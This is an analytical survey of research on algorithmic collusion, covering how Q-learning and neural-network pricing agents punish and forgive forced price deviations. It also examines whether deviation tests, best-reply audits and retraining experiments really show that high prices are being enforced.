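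In another variant, Calvano and colleagues filled the agents' initial tables with the profits they could expect against a rival that plays grim trigger. After training, the profit gain was somewhat lower than usual (0.72), but the punishments were as temporary as before, with a first cut of 10 per cent and an average length of 5.4 periods. Starting with these estimates evidently did not make the agents unforgiving.

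### The graph of strategies

A forced deviation from the long-run prices tests only a few of the 225 states. To see how a pair of agents behaves in the others, Calvano and colleagues draw its two policies as a directed graph. Each state is a dot, with one arrow leading to the prices that the two frozen policies choose next. If the pair has settled at constant prices, the arrow from the dot for those prices points back to the same dot. In an impulse response, the experimenter moves the pair to another dot and follows the arrows.

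In the session that Calvano and colleagues plot, play returns to the long-run prices from every starting state, taking 6 periods on average and 18 at most. Play returns from every state in 92 per cent of the 1,000 sessions. Across all sessions and starting states, Calvano and colleagues report a median return time of 5 periods, and returns rarely take more than 10.

Most walks through the graph pass through a few gateway states. The five busiest account for more than half of the traffic, measured by the number of shortest paths through each state. In the plotted session, prices starting almost anywhere first move towards states where both firms charge about the same low price, then climb to the long-run pair. This explains why the size of a forced cut matters so little. Cuts of different sizes put the firms in different states, but the paths from those states soon merge.

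The agents also respond to a joint deviation much as they do to a single one. Among the sessions that settled at 1.78, the average policy has a spike at the long-run prices and much lower prices everywhere else. It reacts most harshly to large price cuts, but it also punishes price rises, though less harshly. A cartel has no obvious need to deter its members from charging too much, so this part of the pattern looks more like a policy that keeps its high price for one particular state than a threat aimed at undercutting.

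### More firms, more prices and longer memories

Calvano and colleagues describe the punishments among three or four firms as more prolonged and generally harsher than those between two. The figures in their appendix support "more prolonged" better than "harsher". The rivals' first price cut is smaller than in a duopoly, and the punishment is harsher only in total, because prices take much longer to recover.

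The same thing happens when the market keeps two firms but the agents have more prices to choose from or remember two periods instead of one. All of these changes enlarge the Q-table:

| Set-up | Cells in each Q-table | Profit gain | Rival's first cut | Length of punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two firms, 15 prices | 3,375 | 0.85 | 13% | 5.7 |
| Three firms | 50,625 | 0.64 | 8% | 11.7 |
| Three firms, more exploration | 50,625 | 0.75 | 15% | 7.5 |
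| Four firms | 759,375 | 0.56 | 8% | 18.4 |
| Two firms, 50 prices | 125,000 | 0.71 | 6% | 12.7 |
| Two firms, 100 prices | 1,000,000 | 0.70 | 7% | 23.3 |
| Two firms, two-period memory | 759,375 | 0.57 | 3% | 24.0 |

(On the researchers' count, a "deviation" that leaves the price unchanged has a length of 1, so the last column seems to give the period in which the old prices are back.)

The third row suggests that much of this happens because the agents have too little experience. With the same amount of exploration, they visit each cell of a larger table less often. When Calvano and colleagues let three firms explore for longer, and lowered the learning rate to match, the first price cut almost doubled and the punishment became a third shorter. So a long price war in one of these experiments may occur because the agents learned too little about the states on the way back, rather than because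 they learned to punish more harshly.

Random disturbances can weaken the response further. When another firm entered and left the market at random, the first cut shrank to less than 1 per cent.

### Agents that win, stay, lose and shift

*Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (Werner, 2025) uses a much simpler market, in which two or three Q-learning firms sell an identical product to 60 computerised consumers. Each consumer buys one unit from the cheapest seller and pays at most 4. Prices are whole numbers from 0 to 5, and production costs nothing. The competitive benchmark is a price of 1, and the monopoly price is 4. With two firms and one period of memory, there are only 36 states, so a single policy is short enough to write down.

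At the learning parameters that Werner examines most closely, two firms end up at an average price of 3.97. The best-performing agents all follow the same rule: charge 4 if both firms charged 4 in the last period or if both charged 1, and charge 1 in every other state that this play can reach. It closely resembles win-stay lose-shift, a strategy known from the prisoner's dilemma, in which a player repeats an action that went well and changes one that went badly. If both firms follow the rule and an experimenter forces one of them down to 3 for a single period, play goes like this:

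| Period | Deviator's price | Rival's price | Deviator's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 120 |
| 1 | 3 (forced) | 4 | 180 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 30 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 120 |

The deviator gains 60 in period 1 and loses 90 in period 2, a loss worth 85.5 at the time of the cut with a discount factor of 0.95. As in Calvano and colleagues' market, the deviator joins in its own punishment. It has to, because if it charged 2 in period 2 instead of 1, the state would be neither 4 and 4 nor 1 and 1, and the rival would charge 1 again. The firms can return to the high price only after a period in which both charge 1. This is a stick-and-carrot pattern in which the punishment lasts one period and the return to the high price is abrupt rather than gradual.

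The 100 best two-firm agents all use win-stay lose-shift, but Werner ranks agents by a score that favours forgiving ones, because it rewards high profits in all states, including those that follow a deviation. Without that selection, 39 per cent of runs at the same learning parameters produced some version of win-stay lose-shift. Another 39 per cent also punished for one period, but with the two firms charging unequal prices, and 16 per cent punished for longer. In 81 per cent of two-firm runs, the policies made deviations unprofitable. Neither grim trigger nor tit-for-tat appeared in Werner's classification.

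With three firms, one firm can exploit the win-stay lose-shift rule. Each firm now earns 80 at the monopoly price, while an undercutter still takes the whole market and earns 180. A firm facing two win-stay lose-shift agents can charge 3 when they charge 4, join them at 1 for the next period, and then repeat the cycle. It earns 180 and 20 in alternate periods, an average of 100, which is more than the 80 from cooperating. Against a single agent, the same strategy earns an average of 105, less than the 120 from cooperating.

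An agent can punish every undercut, forgive promptly and still be open to repeated exploitation. Werner had human participants play against frozen copies of the trained agents. By the third and last game, an estimated 29 per cent of participants were using this strategy against two agents. The estimate was the same against one agent, where the strategy does not pay.

Training with three firms generally gave less consistent results. The average price was 2.26, and at the chosen parameters 38 per cent of runs produced agents that did not punish. In 46 per cent of runs the punishment lasted more than one period. Among the best performers, most of these longer punishments were unique to one run, in which the firms had learned their own sequence of prices for returning to cooperation.

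### Firms that move in turn

In all these markets the firms set prices simultaneously, whereas in an older model of price competition they take turns. Each firm's price stays in force for two periods, and the firm whose turn it is responds only to its rival's current price, not to its own last one. With 15 possible prices, an agent then has 15 states rather than 225. After a forced undercut, prices can rise again only if one of the firms answers a low price with a higher one, even though its state doesn't record how the low price came about.

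Werner reports that Klein (2021) also found that Q-learning agents punished strongly enough to make collusion worthwhile for each firm. Klein's agents took turns setting prices, and each price was fixed for two periods. Calvano and colleagues have doubts about this framework. Pricing software can change a price very quickly, so a two-period commitment is hard to justify, and the commitment may itself make coordination easier. Preliminary results mentioned by Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, are consistent with easier coordination. His agents more often played best replies to each other and earned higher profits when they moved in turn, though he has not published the details.

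### Neural networks and continuous prices

In his main experiment, Frick returns to simultaneous pricing and Calvano and colleagues' standard market, but replaces the Q-table with a method called soft actor-critic. One neural network, the critic, estimates the long-run profit from a price. Another, the actor, takes the last pair of prices and outputs the mean and spread of the distribution from which the agent draws its next price. Prices can take any value between about 1.43 and 1.97. What an agent learns from one price also changes its estimates for neighbouring prices, so training needs far fewer periods. Frick stops after 50,000, while Q-learning takes around a million.

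Profits are also lower, with an average profit gain of about 0.3 over 100 training runs and a range of 0.1 to 0.6. Agents that priced at random would have a higher gain, about 0.4 by Frick's benchmark and 0.5 by den Boer and colleagues'. The case for collusion therefore depends on the deviation test.

Frick freezes the networks, makes each agent charge its mean price, and lets the pair settle for 50 periods. He then forces one agent to play its static best response for one period, and repeats the test with the other agent. The deviation was unprofitable in 36 per cent of the tests. Even that figure is hard to interpret, because undercutting gains so little. At a profit gain of 0.3, both firms charge about 1.56, and an undercut that the rival doesn't answer raises the deviator's profit by just under 1 per cent for one period, or by 0.01 per cent over the 100 periods that Frick measures. A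 slight dip in the rival's price is enough to turn that gain into a loss. The share of unprofitable deviations was highest, at 41 per cent, after only 10,000 periods, when prices were still close to the Nash level and there was little collusion to protect.

The price paths that Frick plots show a sharp one-period punishment and a gradual return, much like those of the Q-learning agents. But he plots only the cases in which the deviation was unprofitable. A static best response always brings a gain in the period of the cut, so a deviation can lose money overall only if prices are lower afterwards. Selecting the unprofitable cases therefore almost guarantees that every plotted path contains something that looks like punishment. The paths can show how these agents punish and forgive, but not how often they learn to do so, and Frick warns that the paths overstate the reliability of collusive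 learning.

Frick's selection of sessions also undermines one of his comparisons. He finds the responses more uniform than those of Calvano and colleagues' agents, but some of the difference must arise because their published distribution includes the sessions in which the deviation was profitable, and his does not.

About a fifth of the excluded cases also show a punishment followed by a return, but the punishment is too weak to deter the price cut, and further training does not strengthen it. Together with the 36 per cent, these bring the share of all cases with some punishment to roughly half. An average over every run, like the one Calvano and colleagues report, would have shown a much weaker response.

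Forgiveness is more limited in this market than it usually is in theirs. Frick maps every possible starting point for one representative pair and finds two resting points where prices settle, one at a high price and one at the Nash price. The pair returns to the high price after a small deviation but falls to the Nash price and stays there after a large one, so the same two policies can look forgiving or unforgiving depending on the size of the deviation. Other runs have either one or two resting points. When prices are only moderately high, the static best response is a small deviation, so a test that used only that response could miss the second resting point.

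## Whether the deviation pays

When a rival lowers its price after an undercut, this deters undercutting only if it costs the deviator more than the undercut earned. To check, an experimenter compares the deviator's profits on the disturbed and the undisturbed path, discounting each period's difference:

net gain = Σ δ^(t−1) × (profit in period t with the deviation − profit in period t without it), summed over t = 1, 2, 3, …

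The forced deviation happens in period 1. Once both firms are back at their old prices, the differences are zero and the sum can stop.

Suppose both firms in the logit duopoly charge 1.78, so each earns 0.323 per period. One of them cuts its price to its static best response, about 1.605, and earns 0.355, a gain of 0.032. If both firms charge 1.54 in the next period, the deviator earns 0.250, which is 0.073 less than it earned before the cut. At δ = 0.95, that loss is worth 0.069 at the time of the cut. The deviator therefore loses 0.037 overall, even if both prices return to 1.78 immediately afterwards.

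A much milder response would be enough, since one period with both firms pricing at 1.65 cancels the gain. Less patient firms are harder to deter, and with δ below about 0.44 the cut would still be profitable after a single period at 1.54.

### How much the deviator loses

Calvano and colleagues express the net gain as a percentage of discounted profit. A firm that earns 0.323 in every period has a discounted profit of 0.323/0.05 = 6.46, so the loss in the example is only 0.6 per cent. Their agents lost far more, 3 to 4 per cent on average, which is 60 to 80 per cent of one period's profit. To lose that much, the deviator in the example would have to stay at 1.54 for about four periods instead of one. The rival responded in much the same way to small and large forced cuts, so the loss hardly depended on the size of the cut.

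More than 95 per cent of the forced cuts were unprofitable. The share was slightly lower for the static best response across all sessions, including those that settled into cycles, and it fell a long way in some variants of the market that Calvano and colleagues report in their appendix:

| Set-up | Profit gain | Share of cuts that were unprofitable |
|---|---|---|
| Two firms, standard settings | 0.85 | 94% |
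| Three firms | 0.64 | 88% |
| Four firms | 0.56 | 90% |
| Two firms, 100 prices | 0.70 | 99% |
| Two firms, two-period memory | 0.57 | 44% |
| One firm enters and leaves at random | 0.58 | 43% |

With two-period memory or random entry, most price cuts were profitable, yet profits stayed more than halfway from the competitive level to the monopoly level. In the pairs where the cut was profitable, the prospect of losing money on it cannot have kept prices up.

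### From one price cut to every possible plan

A forced price cut tests one deviation, after which the deviator returns to its own policy. Nash equilibrium in the repeated game is a stricter standard, because it requires that no plan earn more against the rival's policy than the deviator's own policy does, including plans that keep changing the price for many periods.

Calvano and colleagues also applied this standard and found that both agents played best replies on path in about half of the sessions, with an average on-path loss of 0.2 per cent of discounted profit. Both agents did so in 67 per cent of the pairs that settled at constant prices, 29 per cent of those that alternated between two states, and under 3 per cent of those in longer cycles. The pairs that played best replies had a profit gain of 0.854, against 0.849 for all pairs, so the high prices did not depend on the agents'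 mistakes.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso repeated the work and got a very different result. Their 1,024 pairs, trained in the same market and tested with frozen policies, had an average price index of 0.67. When the researchers forced one agent to charge its static best response for one period, that agent gained an average of 0.035 in that period and lost an average of 0.208 afterwards. The price cut was unprofitable in 946 pairs (92 per cent). The average net loss of 0.173 is a little under 3 per cent of discounted profit, so the two studies nearly agree on this test.

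They then calculated the most that each agent could earn against its frozen partner. Because the partner's policy is fixed, its price in each of the 225 states is known, and the market becomes a decision problem for one firm. Write r(s) for the partner's price in state s. If the firm charges p in that state, the next state is the pair of prices p and r(s), so the value of playing as well as possible from s onwards satisfies

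V(s) = max over p of [profit from p against r(s) + δ × V(p, r(s))].

One way to solve these 225 equations is to start with any values, put them into the right-hand side, and repeat with the results until the values stop changing. The prices that achieve each maximum form the best plan. The researchers compare this plan's value at the pair's settled prices with what the agent earns by carrying on as before. The comparison fully accounts for the partner's punishments because r(s) contains them.

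The best plan raised discounted profit by 17.5 per cent on average, with a median of 16.2 per cent and a maximum of 93.7 per cent. Only 124 of the 2,048 agents were already playing a best reply, and both agents were doing so in only one pair.

If both firms charge 1.78 and the rival never reacts, a firm can raise its profit by at most 10 per cent by undercutting for ever (0.355 against 0.323). The average gain is larger. Some of it may come from pairs that settled at higher prices, where undercutting can gain more (up to about 15 per cent at 1.85), or from pairs with unequal prices, where the firm with the higher price starts from a low profit. But if both firms settled at 1.78, a gain above 10 per cent means that the plan leads the rival to charge more than 1.78 at least some of the time.

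### How a cut can lose money when a plan makes money

The rival's policy contains a price for every state, but the agents have little experience of most states. A planner can look for states in which the rival's price happens to favor the deviator. Suppose a frozen rival responds to an undercut with 1.54. If the deviator also charges 1.54 in that period, the rival returns to 1.78. If the deviator charges 1.66 instead, suppose the rival moves to 1.85 and stays there as long as the deviator stays at 1.66. This second response is invented, but a poorly trained Q-table could easily contain something like it. The table gives the deviator's price, then the rival's, and the deviator's profit. The forced price is 1.62 because that is the listed price nearest to the best response.

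| Period | Single cut: prices | Profit | Full plan: prices | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.62, 1.78 | 0.355 | 1.62, 1.78 | 0.355 |
| 2 | 1.54, 1.54 | 0.250 | 1.66, 1.54 | 0.230 |
| 3 and later | 1.78, 1.78 | 0.323 | 1.66, 1.85 | 0.383 |

The single cut loses 0.037. The plan loses more in period 2 but then earns 0.060 more than usual in every later period, for a net gain of about 1.02, or 16 per cent of discounted profit. Both begin with the same undercut and receive the same punishment. They differ only in what the deviator does next. In a forced-deviation test, the deviator's next move depends on its own learned policy.

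The one-shot deviation principle in game theory is that if no single change of action is profitable in any state, then no plan with several changes is profitable either. Applying it requires checking every state, on and off path. In the example, the profitable change is to charge 1.66 in period 2, in a state that exists only because of the undercut. An experimenter who forces single deviations only from the settled prices never tests that change. den Boer and colleagues avoid this gap in their two-price market by checking every possible strategy, but 225 states and 15 prices allow far too many strategies to list, so the dynamic programme is needed instead.

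Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that the learned punishments deter only a deviation that no optimiser would choose, and that collusion survives because the agents never try profitable deviations. The finding rules out the claim that their pairs had learned a true equilibrium. Whether it also rules out deterrence depends on what the deviator knows, because the plan that gains 17.5 per cent requires complete knowledge of the partner's table, which no agent in the market has.

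### Whether the two equilibrium checks conflict

Both studies appear to measure how much an agent could gain by playing a best reply to a rival whose strategy is held fixed. But Calvano and colleagues found that both agents were already playing best replies to each other in 505 of 1,000 pairs, while Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found this in one of 1,024 pairs.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso attribute this to a difference in how the loss is defined. As they read the 2020 procedure, the reported loss is what an agent gives up by not changing its price *once*, in an on-path state, before returning to its own policy. By that definition, an agent could have a loss of zero and still miss a plan worth 16 per cent.

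The original wording can support this reading. Calvano and colleagues write that they obtained the agents' true Q-tables by solving a system of linear equations. The equation for a best reply is non-linear because it contains a maximum over future prices. It becomes linear only if something fixes those prices beforehand, most obviously the agent's own policy.

Other passages suggest the opposite. The article describes the next step as finding the best responses to the rival's final strategy. In their appendix, Calvano and colleagues define the loss relative to the maximum payoff an agent could achieve with such a best response. They also conclude that there is "very little scope for exploiting the algorithms", however smart the opponent. A smart opponent would plan several periods ahead, so supporting this conclusion requires the full calculation.

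If the 2020 figures do refer to single changes, they leave enough room for the large gains in the audit. The total gain from a plan is the discounted sum of the gains from its individual steps, where each step's gain is measured as if the agent went back to its old policy afterwards. At δ = 0.95, a gain of 0.9 per cent at every step adds up to about 17.5 per cent. Calvano and colleagues' average loss over all states, most of them off path, was 1.8 per cent. Even if the opening undercut cost 3 per cent, the later steps would need to gain only about 1.1 per cent each. (The sum is approximate, because the percentages in different states have slightly different bases.)

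Differences in training explain at most part of the gap. Besides fixing the length of training, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso restarted play from random prices every 10,000 periods. In the five pairs they trained without restarts and under the original stopping rule, the one-period cut was always unprofitable, but the best plan still gained 10.4 per cent on average. Five pairs are too few to estimate that average precisely, but the on-path loss in the 2020 sessions had a mean of only 0.2 per cent and a standard deviation of 0.4 per cent. If both studies had measured the same thing, five pairs averaging 10.4 per cent would be very unlikely to come from the same population as those sessions.

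In other respects the two populations look alike. About 60 per cent of the audit's pairs settled at constant prices, compared with 64 per cent in 2020, and the shares of unprofitable cuts were 92 and 94 per cent respectively. A difference in measurement is therefore the likelier explanation, but this is an interpretation of someone else's method. The audit also overstates how well the results fit together. It describes the pairs as having no profitable one-step deviation on path, but the one-period cut was profitable in 78 of them.

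A researcher could settle the question by calculating both measures on both sets of pairs. Calvano and colleagues published their simulation programs in *Data and Code for "Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing and Collusion"* (2020), and Lopes de Moraes and De Losso published their trained Q-tables. Until someone does this, the 17.5 per cent figure is well documented for the audit's own pairs but only probable for those of 2020.

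### Retraining one agent against a frozen rival

An agent can also search for a profitable plan by experience. *Algorithmic Collusion Detection* (Courthoud, 2021) trains two Q-learners until their policies are stable, then freezes one and restarts the other's exploration schedule, with its exploration probability back at 100 per cent. Because its rival no longer changes, the retrained agent faces the kind of fixed environment for which Q-learning was designed.

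After retraining, the agent earned more than it had before. When its rival always charged the Nash price, retraining brought no improvement, as the definition of the Nash price implies. Courthoud's market has five prices instead of 15, and its products are much closer substitutes than in the standard market (μ = 0.05). His results are graphs of 100 simulations in a paper he calls preliminary. They still support the audit on the main point, because an agent learned to exploit its former partner without being given the partner's table.

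The agents missed these plans in training because, as Courthoud points out, an agent late in training explores so rarely that it almost never does so twice in a row. It tries an undercut, returns to its policy in the next period, and learns only the value of that sequence. In Calvano and colleagues' market, after a million periods, an agent randomly picks any given price about once in 800 periods, but randomly picks two given prices in succession only about once in 670,000. Training therefore tends to weed out profitable one-period cuts but leave profitable longer plans undiscovered, which is the pattern Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found.

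Courthoud proposes retraining as a test for collusion, on the grounds that the profit rises only if the agents were colluding. But when the price is high, a large gain from retraining is a sign that the rival's policy does not enforce that price against a determined deviator. A retrained agent would gain a great deal against a rival that always charges the monopoly price and never punishes, and nothing against a patient grim-trigger player, because cooperation is already the best reply.

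Since no authority could ask firms to do full retraining in a live market, Courthoud also tries a version that uses only one firm's records. For each combination of state and price, he takes the most recent profit and the state that followed, and calculates the best policy from those. The off-path observations come from exploration the agent had already done. With agents that see both firms' prices, the new policies were clearly more competitive but did not earn significantly more, which he attributes to overfitting. This version can suggest a different price, but it does not yet reliably measure what deviating would earn.

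### When the deviator punishes itself

In another experiment, Courthoud let each agent see only its own last price, so neither could respond to its rival. The agents still settled closer to the monopoly price than to the Nash price. When he forced one of them to undercut, its rival kept its price high. The deviator then cut its own price even further for a few periods before raising it again.

The deviator earned more in the period of the cut and less afterwards. With μ = 0.05, customers go almost entirely to the cheaper firm, so a further cut attracts hardly anybody and simply reduces the margin. Suppose the rival stays at 1.75 throughout:

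| Deviator's price | Deviator's profit |
|---|---|
| 1.75 | 0.374 |
| 1.50 (forced) | 0.497 |
| 1.25 (its own choice afterwards) | 0.250 |

If the deviator charges 1.25 for two periods and then returns to 1.75, the net gain is −0.106. The cut counts as unprofitable under the formula, and a graph of the deviator's profits appears to show successful punishment.

Courthoud argues that this counts as collusion under Harrington's definition, because the strategy rewards a firm for staying at the high price and penalises it for leaving. But the penalty comes from the firm's own mistake, not from a rival trying to deter it. The firm could earn a third more by charging 1.50 in every period, and it fails to do so because it has learned a bad reply to its own last price.

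Sighted agents could make a similar mistake, because the deviator in Calvano and colleagues' test also keeps its price low after its release. In their market, this directly reduces its profit only slightly. Against a rival that stayed at 1.78, a firm could charge anything between about 1.44 and 1.78 and still earn at least 0.323. But staying low may also hurt the deviator indirectly. The rival reacts to both firms' last prices, so a low price can prolong a price war that another reply would have ended sooner. The measured loss of 3 to 4 per cent includes any such errors, and it overstates how much a more skilful deviator would have to lose.

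### Comparing an answered deviation with an unanswered one

An experimenter can isolate the effect of the rival's reaction by adding a third run, in which the deviation takes place but the rival acts as it would have without it. Koulouris and Campajola (2026), in *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes*, do this with two trading agents. Each must sell 100 units of the same asset within ten periods, and every sale lowers the price for both. An agent's cost is the value of its 100 units at the starting price minus the cash it receives for them. If both sell at an even pace, their costs are low, but each can lower its own cost by selling early, before the other's sales have depressed the price.

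The agents are neural networks that see past prices and their own past trades, but not each other's. All ten pairs that the researchers trained had lower costs than in the Nash equilibrium, though higher than with even selling. To find a tempting deviation, Koulouris and Campajola trained a new agent against the pairs' average selling schedule, fixed so that it could not react. They took the first trade of the resulting plan, forced it on one of the original agents, and compared three costs:

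| Run | Deviator | Other agent | Deviator's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deviation | Follows its policy | Follows its policy | C_B |
| Unanswered deviation | Forced first trade, then its policy | Keeps to its undisturbed sales | C_0 |
| Answered deviation | Forced first trade, then its policy | Follows its policy | C_R |

The gain from an unanswered deviation is G = C_B − C_0, and the harm from the other agent's response is H = C_R − C_0. The response deters the deviation if H is at least as large as G. The other agent reacted by selling faster, which lowered the price while the deviator still had units to sell. G was positive and H was larger than G in all 10,000 comparisons. This result held for all ten pairs in both roles, but the comparisons provide less evidence than their number suggests, because each pair and role had 500 almost identical repetitions in a market with practically no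 noise.

The other agent earned almost as much by punishing the deviation as by ignoring it. However, the researchers found similar selling schedules that would have earned the punisher more and harmed the deviator less, so the punishment wasn't simply the most profitable reply. They also report that trades resembling the deviation became rarer later in training, which they interpret as growing deterrence. But the agents' random exploration was shrinking over most of the same period, which would have made any particular unusual trade rarer.

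A further check tests whether the other agent changed the timing of its sales by at least the minimum that could have caused the required loss. It adds no independent evidence, because that minimum is derived from H ≥ G, so any agent that satisfies H ≥ G also passes this check.

Comparing the same three runs also separates the two kinds of loss in the pricing examples. For the standard duopoly, suppose again that both firms charge 1.54 in period 2 and 1.78 from period 3 on. In the unanswered run, the deviator still charges 1.54 in period 2, because its policy reacts to the same period 1 prices, but the rival stays at 1.78.

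| Example | Net gain, unanswered | Net gain, answered | Harm done by the rival's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard duopoly | 0.058 | −0.037 | 0.095 |
| Agents that see only their own price | −0.106 | −0.106 | 0 |

The ordinary net-gain formula gives only the middle column, which shows that both deviations lose money. In the standard duopoly, the rival's response turns a gain into a loss, but for the agents that see only their own price, the response causes none of the loss.

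Part of the harm can still come from the deviator's own errors, since it may react badly to the punishment. Koulouris and Campajola measure this part by holding the punisher's trades fixed and replacing the deviator's trades with those it would have made without the punishment. They do not calculate the best complete plan against an opponent that reacts. Their new agent learned its plan against a fixed schedule, and only the first trade of that plan was tested against an opponent that could respond. A longer deviation might therefore still be profitable, as it was for nearly all of the Q-learning agents in the audit.

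## Other causes of a price fall followed by recovery

After a forced undercut, the rival's price may fall and recover, and the deviator may lose money, even if no agent is enforcing the old price. Critics of the collusion reading have proposed several mechanisms that would produce this pattern. Closer measurement rules out some for Q-learning agents. Others are harder to distinguish from punishment, because a sound punishment strategy can have the same features.

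### Following a cut for the sake of current profit

A firm that cares only about this period's profit will usually lower its price when a competitor does. In the standard market, the static best response is about 1.605 to a competitor's price of 1.78, and about 1.53 to a price of 1.605. If the competitor cuts its price by 0.175, from 1.78 to 1.605, the best response therefore falls by about 0.075, or 0.43 per unit of the cut. Tran and Yu calculate that this ratio ranges from 0.29 to 0.44, depending on the prices and the size of the cut, and they call a response enforcement only if it exceeds this baseline.

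Two firms that best-respond correctly would not be charging 1.78 to begin with. But a firm can follow its competitor the way a best responder does and still charge too much. Suppose each firm overestimates its most profitable price by about 0.175, whatever its competitor charges. Both then settle at 1.78 by mistake. Forcing one of them down to 1.605 for one period has these effects:

| Period | Deviator's price | Rival's price | Change in deviator's profit |
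|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.605 (forced) | 1.78 | +0.032 |
| 2 | 1.78 | 1.705 | −0.041 |
| 3 | 1.748 | 1.78 | +0.010 |
| 4 | 1.78 | 1.767 | −0.007 |

The later changes are tiny, and the total at δ = 0.95 is about −0.003. The rival's price therefore falls, both prices recover and the deviation loses money, even though neither firm has learned anything about deterrence. A permanent cut to 1.70 would raise the deviator's profit by about 1.5 per cent. A test based only on a price fall and a loss would misclassify this pair, but it can be identified by comparison with the baseline.

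Tran and Yu measured Q-learning agents' response at 1.30 ± 0.11 per unit of the price cut, three times a best responder's. Comparison with this baseline matters more for agents with weaker responses, such as some language models.

The baseline assumes that the rival expects the deviator to repeat its last price. In Calvano and colleagues' experiment, the released deviator charges about 1.56 in period 2, and the static best response to 1.56 is 1.51. The rival charges 1.54 on average and earns 0.259 in that period, compared with the 0.204 it would have earned by staying at 1.78. Once both agents have learned to expect a price war, joining it raises an agent's current profit. This makes the punishment credible, but it also means that a response larger than the baseline does not prove that the rival gave up current profit to punish.

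Lopes de Moraes and De Losso tested whether the agents' policies follow best-response logic. For each of their 2,048 agents, they fixed the agent's own last price at its settled value and recorded its reply to every possible last price of its rival. They then compared these replies with the static best responses, using a rank correlation, which is 1 if the two always rise together and 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation averaged 0.18 and ranged from −0.70 to 0.84. The researchers conclude that the policies have no off-path structure that could support a threat.

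A low rank correlation with the best-response curve can show that an agent isn't a best responder, but it is no evidence against punishment, because a punishment strategy need not resemble that curve. A grim-trigger agent that charges 1.78 if its rival did and the Nash price otherwise would have a correlation of about 0.12, lower than the average learned policy's. One that tolerates price rises would have a correlation of 0.85.

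### The same path from strategies that are not in equilibrium

den Boer and colleagues construct a counterexample in their two-price market. Their two firms follow different rules:

- Firm 1 charges the Nash price only if, in the previous period, it charged the Nash price itself and firm 2 charged the monopoly price.
- Firm 2 charges the Nash price only in the same situation, when firm 1 has just undercut it.

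In this example, two firms normally charge the monopoly price. If an experimenter forces firm 1 to undercut in period 1, both firms charge the Nash price in period 2 and return to the monopoly price from period 3. Firm 1 gains 0.030 in period 1 and loses 0.115 in period 2, so the deviation is unprofitable for any discount factor above 0.2653.

Yet the two rules are not an equilibrium, because firm 1 never reacts when firm 2 undercuts. Firm 2 could charge the Nash price forever and earn 0.368 per period instead of 0.338. Nothing enforces firm 2's high price, and a test in which only firm 1 deviates cannot detect this.

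Forcing firm 2 to deviate would expose this particular pair. With 15 prices, testing single price cuts by both firms is not enough, because longer deviations can be profitable where single cuts lose money. den Boer and colleagues therefore want researchers to define a reward–punishment scheme formally and count the runs that satisfy the definition, instead of averaging over runs. They also ask for tests of permanent price cuts and permanent price increases. According to Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, den Boer and colleagues conclude that a systematic test would have to check every unilateral deviation. With two prices there are 256 pairs of strategies to list, but with 15 the number of pairs has 530 digits.

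To test whether learning agents end up with the strategies in the constructed example, den Boer and colleagues trained 1,000 pairs of Q-learners in the two-price market, with δ = 0.95. In 41 per cent of the runs both agents learned win-stay lose-shift, in 2.4 per cent both learned grim trigger, and in 3.6 per cent both always charged the Nash price. The remaining 53 per cent were not in equilibrium. Across all runs, both agents charged the monopoly price about 75 per cent of the time, so about two-fifths of this monopoly pricing came from pairs outside the two collusive equilibria.

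This overstates the share of high prices that nobody enforces. The researchers count a pair as an equilibrium only if both agents play best replies in every state, including states that never arise. Suppose one agent plays win-stay lose-shift and the other follows firm 2's rule from the counterexample. Each punishes the other's undercuts, and at δ = 0.95 neither can profit from any sequence of deviations that starts at the monopoly price. But after its own undercut, the second agent returns to the monopoly price one period too early, which is not a best reply in that off-path state. The pair would therefore be among the 53 per cent, along with pairs that punish nothing.

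### Price wars after price increases

If the rival's response served only to deter undercutting, a forced price *increase* should not provoke it. Epivent and Lambin (2024), in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, found that price increases also led to aggressive price wars. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso repeated the test by forcing one agent up to the monopoly price for one period. The rival lowered its price in 960 of 1,024 pairs, from about 1.78 to about 1.51 on average, and prices then returned as they do after a cut. The rival had lowered its price after an undercut in 1,013 pairs, so the two disturbances had nearly the same effect.

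When one firm raises its price from 1.78 to 1.925 and its rival's price stays the same, the first firm's profit falls from 0.323 to 0.262 and the rival's rises to 0.395. The rival then starts a price war, even though it gained from the increase and has nothing to deter.

Epivent and Lambin also found that agents can settle on outcomes worse than the Nash outcome and punish moves away from them. According to Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, this happens when the list of available prices is shifted below the Nash price, and the agents then punish increases towards the Nash price. The agents therefore learn to defend whatever prices they have settled on, even prices both firms would be better off abandoning.

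Epivent and Lambin concede that such behaviour can occur in equilibrium. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023) make the same point in their reply, *Algorithmic collusion*. They still regard the agents' behaviour as genuine collusion because textbook grim trigger also punishes price increases. However, they find it puzzling that agents learning purely by trial and error would learn to punish price increases, and they call for more research on this.

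A worked example supports their reply. Suppose each firm in the standard market charges 1.78 if both firms charged 1.78 or both charged 1.54 in the last period, and charges 1.54 otherwise. After any disturbance, up or down, large or small, both firms charge 1.54 for one period and then return to 1.78.

A single undercut followed by one period at 1.54 again loses the firm 0.037 overall. Undercutting every second period earns 0.355 and 0.250 alternately, which is worse than earning 0.323 every period. A firm that refuses to join the price war keeps its rival at 1.54 and can earn at most about 0.25 per period. Following the rule is the best reply in all 225 states, so the rule fully enforces the high price even though it cannot distinguish a price cut from a price rise. Its needless reaction to price rises does not reduce profits in settled play, because neither firm raises its price there.

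A reaction to price increases is thus compatible with enforcement, but it does not explain why the agents learned to react. Lambin (2024), in *Less than meets the eye*, argues that high prices and apparent punishments have the same cause. Agents form their first estimates while the others are also experimenting, and those estimates persist after the experimenting stops. On this account, the low prices after a deviation do not sustain the high price.

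den Boer and colleagues calculate that the best reply to a rival that prices at random is 1.58, whatever happened in the last period. An agent whose experience of a state comes from early training, when its rival mostly priced at random, would therefore tend to charge about 1.58 there. If both agents did this after any disturbance, prices would fall by the same amount after large cuts, small cuts and increases, which is easy to check against the data. A single undercut from 1.78 would lose about 0.022 in total, with the firms back at 1.78 a period later.

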